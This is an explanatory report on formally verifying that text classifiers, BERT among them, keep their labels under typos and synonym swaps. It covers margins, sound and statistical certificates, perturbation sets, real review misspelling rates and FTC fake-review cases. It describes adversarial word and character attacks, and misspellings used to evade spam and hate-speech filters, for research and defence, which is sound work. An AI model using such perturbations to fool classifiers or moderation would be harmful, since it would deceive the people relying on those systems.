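# Verifying that text classifiers withstand spelling errors and synonym substitution

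## Text classifiers, small changes of wording, and what it means to verify one

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list. Email services use them to separate spam from ordinary mail, and news sites use them to sort articles by topic. In sentiment analysis, the text is often a review and the labels are "positive" and "negative". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic to fit thousands of labelled examples.

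A neural text classifier can label a review correctly but mislabel it when one letter is mistyped or one word is replaced with a synonym. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) points out that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have the same weakness when used as classifiers. Verifying a classifier means proving that no change of a specified kind alters the label it assigns. What the proof must cover depends on how the classifier processes the review.

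### From review to label

Given the review "very funny film", an invented example whose correct label is positive, a classifier first cuts the text into tokens, the units it treats as single symbols. In some designs every character is a token, so this review has fifteen, counting the spaces. In others every word is a token, and a word missing from the program's fixed vocabulary becomes a generic "unknown" token. Many modern systems use word pieces. In the scheme taught in Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on natural language processing, common words stay whole and rare ones are split into fragments, down to single characters or bytes if necessary. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a language model's tokenizer may cut into "unh", "app" and "iness" instead of the natural "un", "happy" and "ness".

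Suppose the reviewer mistypes "funny" as "fumny". For a character-level classifier, one symbol out of fifteen has changed. A word-level classifier probably loses the word, and with it most of the evidence that the review is favourable. The effect is harder to predict when the classifier uses word pieces. *Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020) describes the effect on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT's tokenizer takes the longest entry in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then does the same with what remains. "Nature" is a single token, but the typo "natuee" becomes "nat", "ue" and "e", and "nat" has nothing to do with nature. Some typos do less harm. In an example from *Adv-BERT* (2020), "robustnesss", with an extra s, splits into "robust", "ness" and "s", so most of the word survives. A typo can also change the number of tokens. In *Investigating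 Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is one token and "youneg" is two. Every later token shifts by one place, which complicates any proof that compares two texts position by position.

The classifier next replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of numbers used in the later arithmetic. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two made-up numbers per token: (0.3, 0.0) for "very", (2.1, 0.3) for "funny" and (0.3, 0.3) for "film". The classifier averages the three vectors, which gives (0.9, 0.2). Its last layer then turns an average (a, b) into a positive score of 2a − b and a negative score of 2b + 0.5. The review scores 1.6 for positive and 0.9 for negative, so the label is positive.

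The simplest film-review classifier in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) follows much the same plan. It starts from 300 numbers per word and passes the average through a small network with a hidden layer of 100. More elaborate designs let neighbouring or distant words affect one another before the model computes the scores. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) describes the general pattern as a series of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the one before, typically forms weighted sums of them and applies a simple function to the results (one common choice turns negative numbers into zero). The last layer holds one score per label. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) has chapters on tokens, embeddings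 and neural networks.

The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. It is 0.7 for "very funny film". The classifier chooses the correct label when the margin is positive and a wrong one when it is negative. The size of the margin is how far the scores must shift relative to each other before the label changes.

Two synonym swaps leave the sentiment as it was for any ordinary reader: "amusing" for "funny" and "movie" for "film". Suppose that the embeddings of the new words are (1.5, 0.3) and (0.0, 0.6). The same arithmetic then gives:

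| Review | Average | Positive score | Negative score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very funny film | (0.9, 0.2) | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| very amusing film | (0.7, 0.2) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| very funny movie | (0.8, 0.3) | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| very amusing movie | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.2 |

Neither swap alone changes the classifier's label, but together they make it classify a favourable review as negative. Checking the swaps one at a time would miss this error.

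### Testing, attack and verification

The four rows of the table form a small perturbation set, meaning all the versions of one text to which the classifier must give the same label. Several methods can check whether it does.

Testing means running the classifier on some of the versions. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, replaced a fixed share of the characters in each text with neighbouring keys on the keyboard, choosing the characters at random to model the average case. Such a test estimates how often the classifier errs under that kind of noise. It is weak evidence about the worst version, which a random draw may well miss.

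An attack is a deliberate search for a version of a text that the classifier gets wrong. The search is usually guided, for example by calculating which replacement would lower the margin fastest. A single success proves that the classifier is not robust on that text. For the toy classifier, "very amusing movie" is such a success, and anyone can confirm it by running the program once. A failed attack proves much less, because the search may have missed a version that would have succeeded.

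Verification concerns every version at once. In the notation of Bouri and colleagues, the claim is that f(x′) = f(x) = y for all x′ in the perturbation set, where f is the classifier, x the original text and y its correct label. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, turn this into a minimisation problem: find the smallest margin anywhere in the set. If it is above zero, no allowed version can change the label. In the toy example it is −0.2, so the claim is false. (Huang and colleagues also accept a margin of exactly zero, a tie between two labels. The difference hardly ever matters in practice.)

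The obvious way to find the smallest margin is to try every version of the text. This exhaustive testing settles whether the classifier withstands the changes, but it is slow. Huang and colleagues take the sentence "you 've seen them a million times" and allow up to three typos, each replacing a character with one nearby on the keyboard, which gives 2,951 altered versions. A review of twenty words, each with five permitted forms, has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion. A practical verifier therefore has to handle all the versions together, usually by calculating a lower bound on the margin.

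### Sound, complete and statistical certificates

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a text when some allowed alteration would change the classifier's label. It is complete if it always reaches a definite answer, so that a refusal to certify means such an alteration exists. According to Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, a complete verifier returns true or false, while an incomplete one returns true or unknown.

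An "unknown" result is not by itself evidence of a fault in the classifier. Suppose that the smallest margin of a review is 0.2, but the verifier's cautious calculation shows only that it is no lower than −0.1. The review is robust, but it gets no certificate. Jia and colleagues explain why this can happen with their own method. The calculation covers every outcome that the substitutions can produce and some that they cannot, and a failure among these extra outcomes may not correspond to any actual text.

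Researchers accept incomplete verifiers because complete ones take so much computation. Li and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete for a common type of network, and the running time of the complete methods they survey grows exponentially with network size in the worst case. A looser calculation is faster but certifies less.

Proofs of soundness assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their numbers. Li and colleagues report that other researchers have exploited rounding errors to make theoretically sound verifiers give wrong results. This is a reason to ask how a verifier handles rounding before relying on a margin only slightly above zero.

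A deterministic certificate is always true if the verifier is sound, while a statistical certificate has a small, stated chance of being false. Statistical certificates usually come from randomised smoothing, which builds a new classifier from an existing one. The version in *CluCERT* (2025) masks some words of the text at random, fills the gaps with words of similar meaning and records the label that the existing classifier gives. The new classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability over all such random copies. In practice, that probability has to be estimated from a sample, so the certificate may be false. Casadio and colleagues give 0.01 per cent as a typical chance of a false certificate, although the error levels in their list of smoothing methods for text range from 0.1 to 5 per cent. They do not consider such methods strictly sound. The certificate also covers only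 the new classifier, not the existing one used on its own.

### How the accuracies are ordered

Papers report these answers as percentages of a test set. Suppose a test set has ten reviews, one rule defines which alterations are allowed, and someone has run one classifier on every allowed version of every review.

| Reviews | Unaltered text | Under attack | Every allowed version | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
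| 1, 2, 3, 4 | right | right | all right | certified |
| 5, 6 | right | right | all right | unknown |
| 7 | right | right | one wrong | unknown |
| 8, 9 | right | wrong | some wrong | unknown |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | some wrong | unknown |
| **Share right or certified** | **90%** | **70%** | **60%** | **40%** |

Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered reviews that the classifier labels correctly, is 90 per cent. Adversarial accuracy, the share it still labels correctly after this attack, is 70 per cent. Robust accuracy, the share it labels correctly under every allowed alteration, is 60 per cent. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, call this exhaustive accuracy. They define it as an average over the n test texts, where a text scores 1 if the classifier is correct on every member of its perturbation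 set and 0 if it is wrong on even one. Certified accuracy, the share proved to be correct under every allowed alteration, is 40 per cent.

The order of the last three figures is no accident of the example:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy

If the verifier is sound, every review it certifies is robust, and every robust review survives any attack that keeps to the allowed alterations. This holds regardless of how the classifier works or how clever the attack is. Clean accuracy is at least as high as certified accuracy, robust accuracy and accuracy under attack, as long as the unaltered text counts as one of the allowed versions.

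For long reviews nobody can fill in the fourth column, so the other two have to be used instead. We would then know only that this classifier's robust accuracy lies between 40 and 70 per cent. Reviews 5, 6 and 7 would look alike, since each survived the attack and none has a certificate. A better attack might succeed on review 7, and a tighter verifier might certify 5 and 6. A high adversarial accuracy with a low certified accuracy can result from a weak attack, a loose verifier or both, and we cannot tell which from the two figures alone.

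The comparison holds only for the same classifier, test texts and perturbation set. An attack that inserts letters can push adversarial accuracy below a certified accuracy that covers only letter replacements, without contradicting it. Statistical certificates need even more care, because they apply to the smoothed classifier and a few of them may be false.

The four percentages don't measure whether the perturbation set was sensible. A thesaurus may list "odd" as a synonym for "funny", but "very odd film" is hardly praise. A classifier that labels both "very funny film" and "very odd film" positive would be certified as robust to the substitution even though the second label is wrong. Only human readers can judge whether an altered review has kept its meaning. Collections of real reviews show which misspellings and phrases people actually use, but not how a classifier would behave on wording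 that doesn't appear in them.

### The recurring datasets

Most of the experiments use a few public collections of labelled text. IMDB consists of full-length film reviews labelled positive or negative, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains single sentences from film reviews, rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Its two-label version, SST-2, has 67,349 training texts and 872 test texts in the split that Kumar and colleagues used. A paper that uses the name SST may mean the two-label version, since the SST examples that Huang and colleagues print are marked only plus or minus. Yelp is a much larger collection of customer reviews of restaurants and other businesses. AG News contains short news items labelled with one of four topics rather than by sentiment, so it is useful for checking whether a finding about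 reviews also holds for another kind of classification.

Casadio and colleagues found that papers on verifying text classifiers seldom explain why they use these collections, and suggest the reason may be that everyone else in the field already uses them.

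## Misspellings and varied wording in real reviews

Companies use sentiment classifiers to track customers' opinions of their products. Kumar and colleagues list this among the uses for which businesses were testing BERT in 2020, along with chatbots and sorting support requests. Customers type on phones, in a hurry and sometimes in a second language, so a classifier that fails on misspelled words will make mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. The number of mistakes depends on how often reviewers misspell words and how much each misspelling affects the classifier.

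### How often reviewers misspell words

An undated Priceonomics analysis covered 100,000 product reviews from the data company Datafiniti. A spell checker found no errors in 72 per cent of the reviews and three or more in 5 per cent. Most of the reviews had fewer than 26 words, which helps to explain why so many had no errors. Five-star reviews had errors in 1.6 per cent of their words, one-star reviews in 2.0 per cent, and three-star reviews in about 2.2 per cent, the highest rate. Of the reviews containing a contraction such as "can't", 18 per cent of the five-star ones and 29 per cent of the four-star ones had at least one apostrophe error.

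A spell checker misses any misspelling that forms another word, such as "brake" for "break", and it may flag a correctly spelled brand name. One hand count, for a paper in the *Proceedings of the 17th Dutch-Belgian Information Retrieval Workshop* (2018), gave a lower figure. An annotator went through 500 randomly selected posts, and a second person checked the mistakes. Distinct misspellings came to 0.39 per cent of the tokens in one half of the sample and 0.31 per cent in the other. This count also left out mistakes that form real words.

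Error rates are much higher when grammar and punctuation are counted as well as spelling. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava et al., 2021) reports such rates for collections of writing corrected by annotators. The rate was 4.7 per cent of tokens for native English-speaking students, and between 6.6 and 11.7 per cent in three collections by people learning English. Essays may understate the errors in casual writing. In Czech, the rate was 5.8 per cent for native students but 15.6 per cent for native speakers in web discussions. For spelling alone in English product reviews, about two words in a hundred is a reasonable working figure.

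Some unusual spellings are deliberate. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) discusses writers who stretch a word for emphasis, as in "goooood". It cites Nguyen and Grieve, who studied posts from Reddit and Twitter and found that embeddings captured such spellings to some extent. This is probably because people stretch words in consistent ways to signal an opinion, whereas accidental typos follow no such pattern.

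Many industrial systems run a spelling corrector before the classifier. This removes some of the problem, but Sperduti and Moreo do not think it is enough. Often no single form is correct ("labor" and "labour" are both standard), and a corrector can erase dialect features that carry information. Correcting "goooood" to "good" would also discard the reviewer's emphasis.

### What happens to a misspelled word

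The typo "natuee" comes from a favourable IMDB review in which Kumar and colleagues replaced 5 per cent of the characters. The original sentence praises a film that "communicates something rather beautiful about human nature". The tokenizer also split other misspelled words in the sentence, dividing "rathee" (originally "rather") into "rat" and "hee", and "8ts" (originally "its") into "8" and "ts". The sentence grew from 13 tokens to 17.

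Each piece has an embedding learned from its uses in other text. The embedding of "rat" reflects texts about rats, and adding the one for "hee" does not produce anything close to "rather". Later layers combine information from neighbouring tokens and may correct some of the error. They have a good chance in this sentence because "beautiful" is intact. A typo in that word would have removed the clearest sign that the review was favourable.

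Sperduti and Moreo describe a study in which Benamar and others measured how far misspellings move word embeddings in two French versions of BERT. Benamar and others compared 100 misspelled words with their correct forms in each of three collections, using cosine similarity, which is 100 per cent when two vectors point in the same direction and zero when they are at right angles. The average similarity was 39 per cent for medical texts, 27 per cent for emails and 19 per cent for legal texts.

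Whole-word tokens do not solve the problem, since every misspelling then becomes the same "unknown" token. Kumar and colleagues tested them on a task in which BERT rates how similar two sentences are and is scored on how well its ratings agree with human ones. With 10 per cent of characters replaced, the score was 0.65 with word pieces and 0.41 with whole words. The comparison is somewhat unfair to whole words, because the researchers changed the tokenizer without retraining BERT from scratch. Even on clean text, whole words scored 0.69 and word pieces 0.89.

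### How accuracy falls as errors increase

The same researchers measured how their random keyboard typos affected sentiment analysis. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of texts labelled positive that really are positive with the share of positive texts that the classifier finds. A perfect score is 1. The second column of the table, calculated for this report, gives the chance that a five-letter word contains at least one replaced character, so that the typos can be compared with the error rates above.

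| Characters replaced | Five-letter words damaged | F1 on IMDB | F1 on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 2.5% | 12% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 23% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 41% | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 15% | 56% | 0.51 | 0.60 |

These are large losses, but even the lightest noise damages about six times as many words as the spell checker found misspelled in one-star reviews. If the score falls linearly between the first two rows, misspelling 2 per cent of words would lower the IMDB score by only about 0.01. Kumar and colleagues did not test a level that low. Náplava and colleagues found a roughly linear decline as errors increased, but in other tasks (grammatical analysis, name recognition and machine translation).

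Kumar and colleagues added the typos before dividing the data into training and test sets, so BERT was trained on the same kind of errors it was tested on. A classifier trained only on clean reviews might do worse. Sperduti and Moreo describe experiments by Heigold and others in which models were noticeably less accurate on kinds of misspelling absent from their training data.

Other models of the period had the same weakness. In tests by Moradi and Samwald (2021), which Sperduti and Moreo summarise, artificial misspellings reduced the accuracy of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, by 30 per cent in sentiment analysis. Errors can do less harm when the task is to sort texts by topic. Agarwal and others reported in 2007 that errors in up to 40 per cent of words harmed two older kinds of topic classifier less than the researchers had expected. They suggested that many of the damaged words carried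 little information and that plenty of clues to the topic remained. This result may not apply to short reviews, which may have only one or two words that reveal their sentiment.

Natural errors usually do less harm than random ones. Agarwal's group also tested classifiers on emails, text messages and call-centre logs, and they did better on these than on artificially damaged text. Real writers repeat the same abbreviations and mistakes, so a classifier can learn them. Ravichander and others (2021) asked people to retype questions without correcting their slips, then gave the retyped questions to question-answering systems. Every system lost accuracy, but artificial errors reduced it slightly more on average. Experiments with random typos therefore probably exaggerate the effect of everyday misspellings on a classifier.

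Recent evidence on large language models comes mainly from tasks other than sentiment analysis. The closest task in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) is natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On this task, Qwen models lost almost no accuracy at a typo rate of 10 per cent. OLMo models, which were trained mostly on one language, lost less than ten percentage points even at 70 per cent. Accuracy fell more on arithmetic problems, with Qwen dropping from about 40 per cent on clean text to about 27 per cent at the highest typo rate.

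*Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) used more than 40,000 real typos from Wikipedia's editing history. BLOOM and Falcon, two older language models, were more vulnerable than models of other designs, especially at recognising names. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* added typos to one to sixteen tokens and found that larger models lost some accuracy, but less than smaller ones.

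A current large language model would probably handle an ordinary misspelled review better than BERT, since judging sentiment is closer to the inference task than to arithmetic. This prediction extrapolates from other tasks. Sperduti and Moreo note that research on countering misspellings has declined since large language models appeared, probably because experiments on these models are expensive.

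### How wrong labels affect an average

A company often cares more about the share of favourable reviews than about any one review, and wrong labels can partly cancel out in that share. Suppose 700 of a product's 1,000 reviews are favourable, and the classifier mislabels each review with probability 0.1, regardless of its author or subject. On average, it labels 70 favourable reviews as negative and 30 unfavourable ones as positive. The 30 errors in one direction offset 30 of the 70 in the other, so the reported share is 66 per cent instead of 70.

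In general, if p is the true favourable share and e is the error rate, the average reported share is

e + (1 − 2e)p

With an error rate of e = 0.1 and a true share of p = 0.7, the measured share is 0.66. A company that knows its classifier's error rate can recover the true share by reversing the calculation: (0.66 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.7. Chance typically shifts the result by about one percentage point for 1,000 reviews and a tenth of a point for 100,000.

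Errors do not cancel out when they are all in the same direction. Suppose the classifier again makes 100 mistakes, but all of them are on favourable reviews, because fans of this product praise it with a slang word that the classifier treats as a complaint. The reported share is then 60 per cent. Collecting more reviews does not help, since the new ones contain the same word.

Comparisons between products can be wrong even if the classifier errs in both directions. Suppose two products each have 80 per cent favourable reviews. One sells mainly to native speakers, and the classifier mislabels 5 per cent of their reviews. The other sells mainly to people writing in a second language, and the classifier mislabels 15 per cent of theirs. The formula gives reported favourable shares of 77 and 71 per cent, so the second product looks six points worse although customers like both equally.

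The error rates in these examples are invented, but misspellings do vary with the writer and the opinion. In the collections that Náplava and colleagues used, learners of English make more errors than native students, and the Priceonomics figures differ between star ratings. These differences make biased averages plausible but don't show how large the bias is for any particular classifier. A company could measure it by having people label a sample of reviews from each group.

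### Why anyone would manipulate reviews

Good ratings are worth money to a business. For *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011), Michael Luca of Harvard Business School combined Yelp ratings with restaurant revenues reported to Washington State's tax authority. The data covered all Seattle restaurants from 2003 to 2009, according to Harvard Magazine's *HBS Study Finds Positive Yelp Reviews Boost Business* (2011).

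Good restaurants earn more for reasons other than their ratings, so comparing high-rated and low-rated restaurants would show little about the effect of ratings. Luca instead used the fact that Yelp displays a rounded average. Two restaurants with almost identical averages can show different ratings if one falls just above a rounding threshold and the other just below, so a jump in revenue at the threshold is probably an effect of the displayed rating. He found that one extra star raised revenue by 5 to 9 per cent. Independent restaurants accounted for the effect, and chains saw none. Customers rather than a classifier gave these stars, so the finding applies to automatic sentiment scores only where a site uses them to rank or display businesses.

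Some sellers respond to this incentive with fake reviews. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites a study published by the British government in 2023, which found that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake. Most of the fakes were positive. Meng and colleagues also asked people to tell real reviews from ones written by a language model. The participants were right 50.8 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, and language models did no better.

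In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has had a specific rule on reviews since 21 October 2024. According to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026), the rule prohibits six kinds of practice:

- writing, buying, selling or publishing fake reviews
- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, or negative
- posting reviews by company insiders without disclosing the connection
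- running a review site that falsely appears independent
- suppressing reviews through intimidation, or publishing a selection as if it were representative
- misusing fake signs of popularity, such as purchased followers

Civil penalties for violating the FTC's Consumer Reviews Rule can exceed $53,000 per violation. Enforcement began slowly. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*, the FTC took its first public step on 22 December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten companies it did not name.

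In April 2026, the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements meant to make children taller, of publishing several thousand five-star reviews by its own employees. The FTC's final order imposes a $4 million judgment, but once the company and its two principals have paid $750,000, the rest is suspended. In May, the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service over fake five-star reviews for home-repair businesses that did not exist.

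Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) describes two October lawsuits that show what the rule covers. The agency used the rule against Digital Forensics, which allegedly had employees post fake reviews and paid outsiders, including rideshare drivers, to write more. It sued GovAssist, which allegedly advertised fabricated reviews on another company's site, under its general power to act against deception instead of the rule. The rule's provisions on fake reviews cover only those who write, create, buy or sell them, and the GovAssist complaint does not identify who did so.

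### Fake reviews and reworded reviews

These cases all concern who wrote a review, whether the experience was real, or how a business presented the reviews. Rewording a review to change a classifier's label is different, because the reviewer may be a real customer with an honest opinion, and a human reader may see nothing wrong. "Very amusing movie" is still praise, even though the toy classifier labels it negative. A review can also be both fake and reworded, for instance if a forger chooses phrases to get past a detector. Meng and colleagues found that language models judging whether reviews were genuine relied on superficial features such as length, which a forger can easily alter.

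The L.A. Times' *Shein to pay $100 million to settle claims it deceived U.S. shoppers* (2026) reports that the FTC alleged the clothing retailer used a filter that automatically approved four- and five-star reviews containing terms such as "comfy" or "as pictured". Reviews with similar wording but only one to three stars allegedly went through extra screening. A customer who mistyped "comfy" could have missed automatic approval, depending on how the filter matched words. The complaint is about Shein's treatment of the reviews and does not accuse customers of choosing words to exploit the filter. Shein agreed to settle for $100 million without admitting the allegations. ConsumerAffairs' *Shein agrees to $100 million settlement over shipping and product reviews* notes that the settlement still needs a judge's approval.

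In neighbouring fields, people disguise words by misspelling them to get past spam filters and automatic hate-speech moderation, as Sperduti and Moreo describe. They also summarise a test by Röttger and others (2021) of hate-speech detectors, including two commercial products, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. All the detectors struggled with altered spellings, although Perspective did markedly better than the rest.

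There appears to be no well-documented case of someone rewording reviews to change the labels a commercial sentiment classifier gives them. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that this does not happen, because a reworded review looks like any other and an outsider rarely knows what label a company's classifier gave it. People may have little incentive to do this on sites where customers supply a star rating, since the site then does not need to infer their opinion from the text.

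### Why average results miss the worst wording

Results on typical text do not show how a classifier performs on the worst wording that a rule allows. Even a collection of a million reviews contains only one version of each, not the thousands of others that the customer might have typed. Random typos also tend to land on unimportant words. Kumar and colleagues point out that mistakes in the most informative words did the most damage in the experiments in *Adv-BERT*, which is why a deliberate search can change a classifier's output when random typos do not.

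Huang and colleagues' seven-word sentence has 2,951 altered versions. If the classifier gets exactly one of them wrong, a test of 100 versions drawn at random has about a 3 per cent chance of including it. The test would almost always show perfect accuracy even though the classifier is not robust on that sentence.

A larger sample does not change this much for longer texts. If a classifier labels 300 random versions of a review correctly, we can be about 95 per cent confident that it errs on fewer than 1 per cent of all versions. That is reassuring if customers choose their wording without regard to the classifier. But the twenty-word review has 95 trillion versions, so the classifier could still misclassify up to about 950 billion of them, and an attacker needs only one.

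## How the robustness property is written down

Verification requires an exact statement of which altered versions of a text count and what label the classifier must give them. This statement differs between papers, so a certificate can mean rather different things.

### The property for one text

Let x be a text, y its correct label and B(x) its perturbation set. Write f_c(x) for the score that the classifier gives to label c. The classifier is robust on x if

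f_y(x′) > f_c(x′) for every text x′ in B(x) and every label c other than y

This requires one comparison per altered text for a film review with two possible labels, and three for an AG News item with four possible topics. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) writes the same condition as a positive margin for every x′.

Some papers state the condition in terms of a different label. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), which studies transformers, the type of network to which BERT belongs, requires the classifier to keep the label it gave the unaltered text, whether or not that label is correct. A classifier that labels a favourable review negative, and continues to do so under every permitted change, meets this condition for that review without ever giving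 the correct label. A classifier that labels every review positive meets the condition on every text, but if half the reviews are negative, it keeps the correct label on only half of them.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) requires both conditions by writing y = f(x) = f(x′), where f(x) is the label with the highest score. The two conditions agree on any text that the classifier originally labels correctly, so converting one percentage into the other is easy if the paper gives enough detail. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly, and 700 of those keep their label under every permitted change, as do 60 of the 100 it gets wrong. Then 70 per cent of the reviews keep the correct label, and 76 per cent keep the original prediction.

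Requiring a classifier to keep its original prediction is a weaker condition than requiring it to predict the correct label, but it is the only one a company can check on a new review. Nobody has labelled that review yet, so a verifier can show that the prediction is stable but not that it is correct.

Requiring a single label can also be too strict. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing Robustness Against Character-Level Perturbations for Neural Network Language Models*, define robustness with a set of acceptable outputs. For a classifier, this set normally contains only the original label. On the five-step SST scale, though, it could include both "positive" and "very positive" for a favourable sentence, and a change to "negative" would still count as a failure.

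### One text or all texts

A certificate for "very funny film" covers only the allowed versions of that review, so it doesn't apply to "very dull film". If the certificate allows one swap, it covers "very amusing film" but not texts that take two swaps to reach.

Robust accuracy combines these separate results into one figure. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, write it as

E [ min over x′ in B(x) of 1{f(x′) = y} ]

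The minimum is 1 if the classifier labels every version correctly and 0 otherwise. E is the average over texts and labels drawn at random from the kind of material the classifier will face. Researchers estimate this average from a test set. If 700 of 1,000 randomly chosen reviews pass, robust accuracy on similar reviews is about 70 per cent, give or take three points. Any particular new review may still be among the 30 per cent or so that fail.

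The robustness requirement makes sense only for chosen texts and a limited set of changes to them, because no useful classifier could satisfy it for every possible text. Changing one letter turns "good" into "goad", deleting one turns "goad" into "gad", and changing one more turns "gad" into "bad". A classifier whose prediction never changed under a single-letter edit would therefore have to give "a good film" and "a bad film" the same label. Since a series of such edits can turn any text into any other, it would have to give all texts the same label.

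### Replacing words

The most common perturbation sets in work on reviews let an attacker replace words with similar ones. For the word at position i of text x, let S(x, i) be its substitution set, the words allowed in that position, including the original. Jia and colleagues allow any combination of replacements:

B(x) = { x′ : x′ᵢ is in S(x, i) for every position i }

For "very funny film", the substitution sets could be {very}, {funny, amusing} and {film, movie}. The formula then gives the four reviews that the toy classifier scored earlier. Jones and colleagues use the same formula for spelling errors, but each word's set contains permitted typos instead of synonyms, so every word can contain a typo at the same time.

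An edit budget limits how many words may change together. Ye and colleagues write the set with at most R replacements as

B_R(x) = { x′ in B(x) : x′ᵢ ≠ xᵢ for at most R positions i }

The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. Setting R, the limit on this distance, to the length of the text removes the limit and gives the formula of Jia and colleagues again. Ye and colleagues mostly work with this unlimited case because it is the hardest.

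A certificate for a budget of three also covers budgets of one and two, because the smaller sets lie inside the larger one. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, call the largest budget that a classifier withstands on a text its maximum robustness radius. For the toy classifier and "very funny film", the radius is one, because the label changes only when both swaps are made. The certified radius, which is the largest budget that an incomplete verifier can certify, may be smaller.

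The same budget is a much weaker test for a long text than for a short one. Changing three words replaces the whole of the review "very funny film" but is hardly noticeable in a 300-word review. Ma and colleagues therefore measure the amount of change as a density, the share of elements altered. A density of 0.2 permits three changed characters in "very funny film", which has fifteen, and 300 in a review of 1,500 characters.

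### Changing characters

For a character-level classifier, the same formulas apply with characters in place of words. Huang and colleagues allow up to δ characters to change, each to a neighbour on an American keyboard, so "seen" can become "sern". The sizes they publish for the set of allowed strings show that each letter has only one permitted replacement, rather than any adjacent key.

Keyboard replacements leave out missing and extra letters. To include these, Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. It has a step-by-step definition:

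- If one text is empty, the distance is the length of the other.
- If both texts begin with the same character, remove it from both and measure what remains.
- If they begin with different characters, remove the first character from one text, from the other or from both. Take whichever option leaves the smallest distance, and add one.

To compare "funny" with "funy", we remove the matching "f", "u" and "n", which leaves "ny" and "y". Removing the "n" from "ny" makes the remainders identical, so the distance is one. With d for this distance, the perturbation set is

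B_k(x) = { x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ k }

Here an inserted or replacement character can be any symbol in the alphabet. Typing "flim" for "film" swaps two adjacent letters, which counts as two edits, so a certificate for k = 1 does not cover this common typo.

A limit on edits to the whole text and a limit on edits to each word also allow different sets of texts. Jones and colleagues allow one edit per word, so a twenty-word review may contain twenty typos. A Levenshtein distance limit of two on the whole text allows only two edits, but both may be in the same word. Neither set contains the other, so a certificate for one does not imply a certificate for the other.

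Insertions and deletions also shift every later character. Ma and colleagues avoid this in their notation by treating all changes as replacements. They delete a character by replacing it with an empty one, and insert "c" beside "a" by replacing "a" with "ac" or "ca". The set is again one list of options per position, although the classifier still receives a text of a different length.

Their framework also gives each position a probability of being altered. Ma and colleagues use these probabilities to generate randomly altered texts as training examples. The probabilities hardly matter in a claim about every altered version, because such a claim covers a one-in-a-million typo as well as a common one and excludes only typos with a probability of zero.

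### Regions of embedding vectors

The sets so far contain texts. Some verifiers instead work with a region of embedding vectors. Liu and colleagues choose a set D of word positions and let the vector at each of these positions move by up to a distance ε:

‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε for every position i in D

In this formula, xᵢ is the embedding of the word at position i, and p determines how distance is measured. Setting p = 2 gives the ordinary straight-line distance, while p = ∞ gives the largest difference in any one coordinate. Liu and colleagues search for the largest ε at which they can certify the classifier. They point out that such a certificate also rules out any synonym attack that stays within the region.

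One has to check which synonyms the region contains, and enlarging it to include a synonym can also bring in vectors on which the classifier fails but that belong to no word. In the toy classifier, the vectors for "funny" (2.1, 0.3) and "amusing" (1.5, 0.3) are 0.6 apart when p = ∞, so the region around "funny" needs an ε of at least 0.6 to cover "amusing". That region also contains (1.5, 0.9), which belongs to no word in the example. Replacing "funny" with that vector gives a positive score of 1.0 and a negative score of 1.3, so the classifier fails the test, even though it labels the text correctly with "amusing", by a margin of 0.3.

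A smaller region can include too little. The toy classifier withstands any movement of the "funny" vector up to an ε of just under 0.42. A certificate at that distance is valid, but "amusing" lies outside the region, so the certificate doesn't cover the only substitution we wanted to check.

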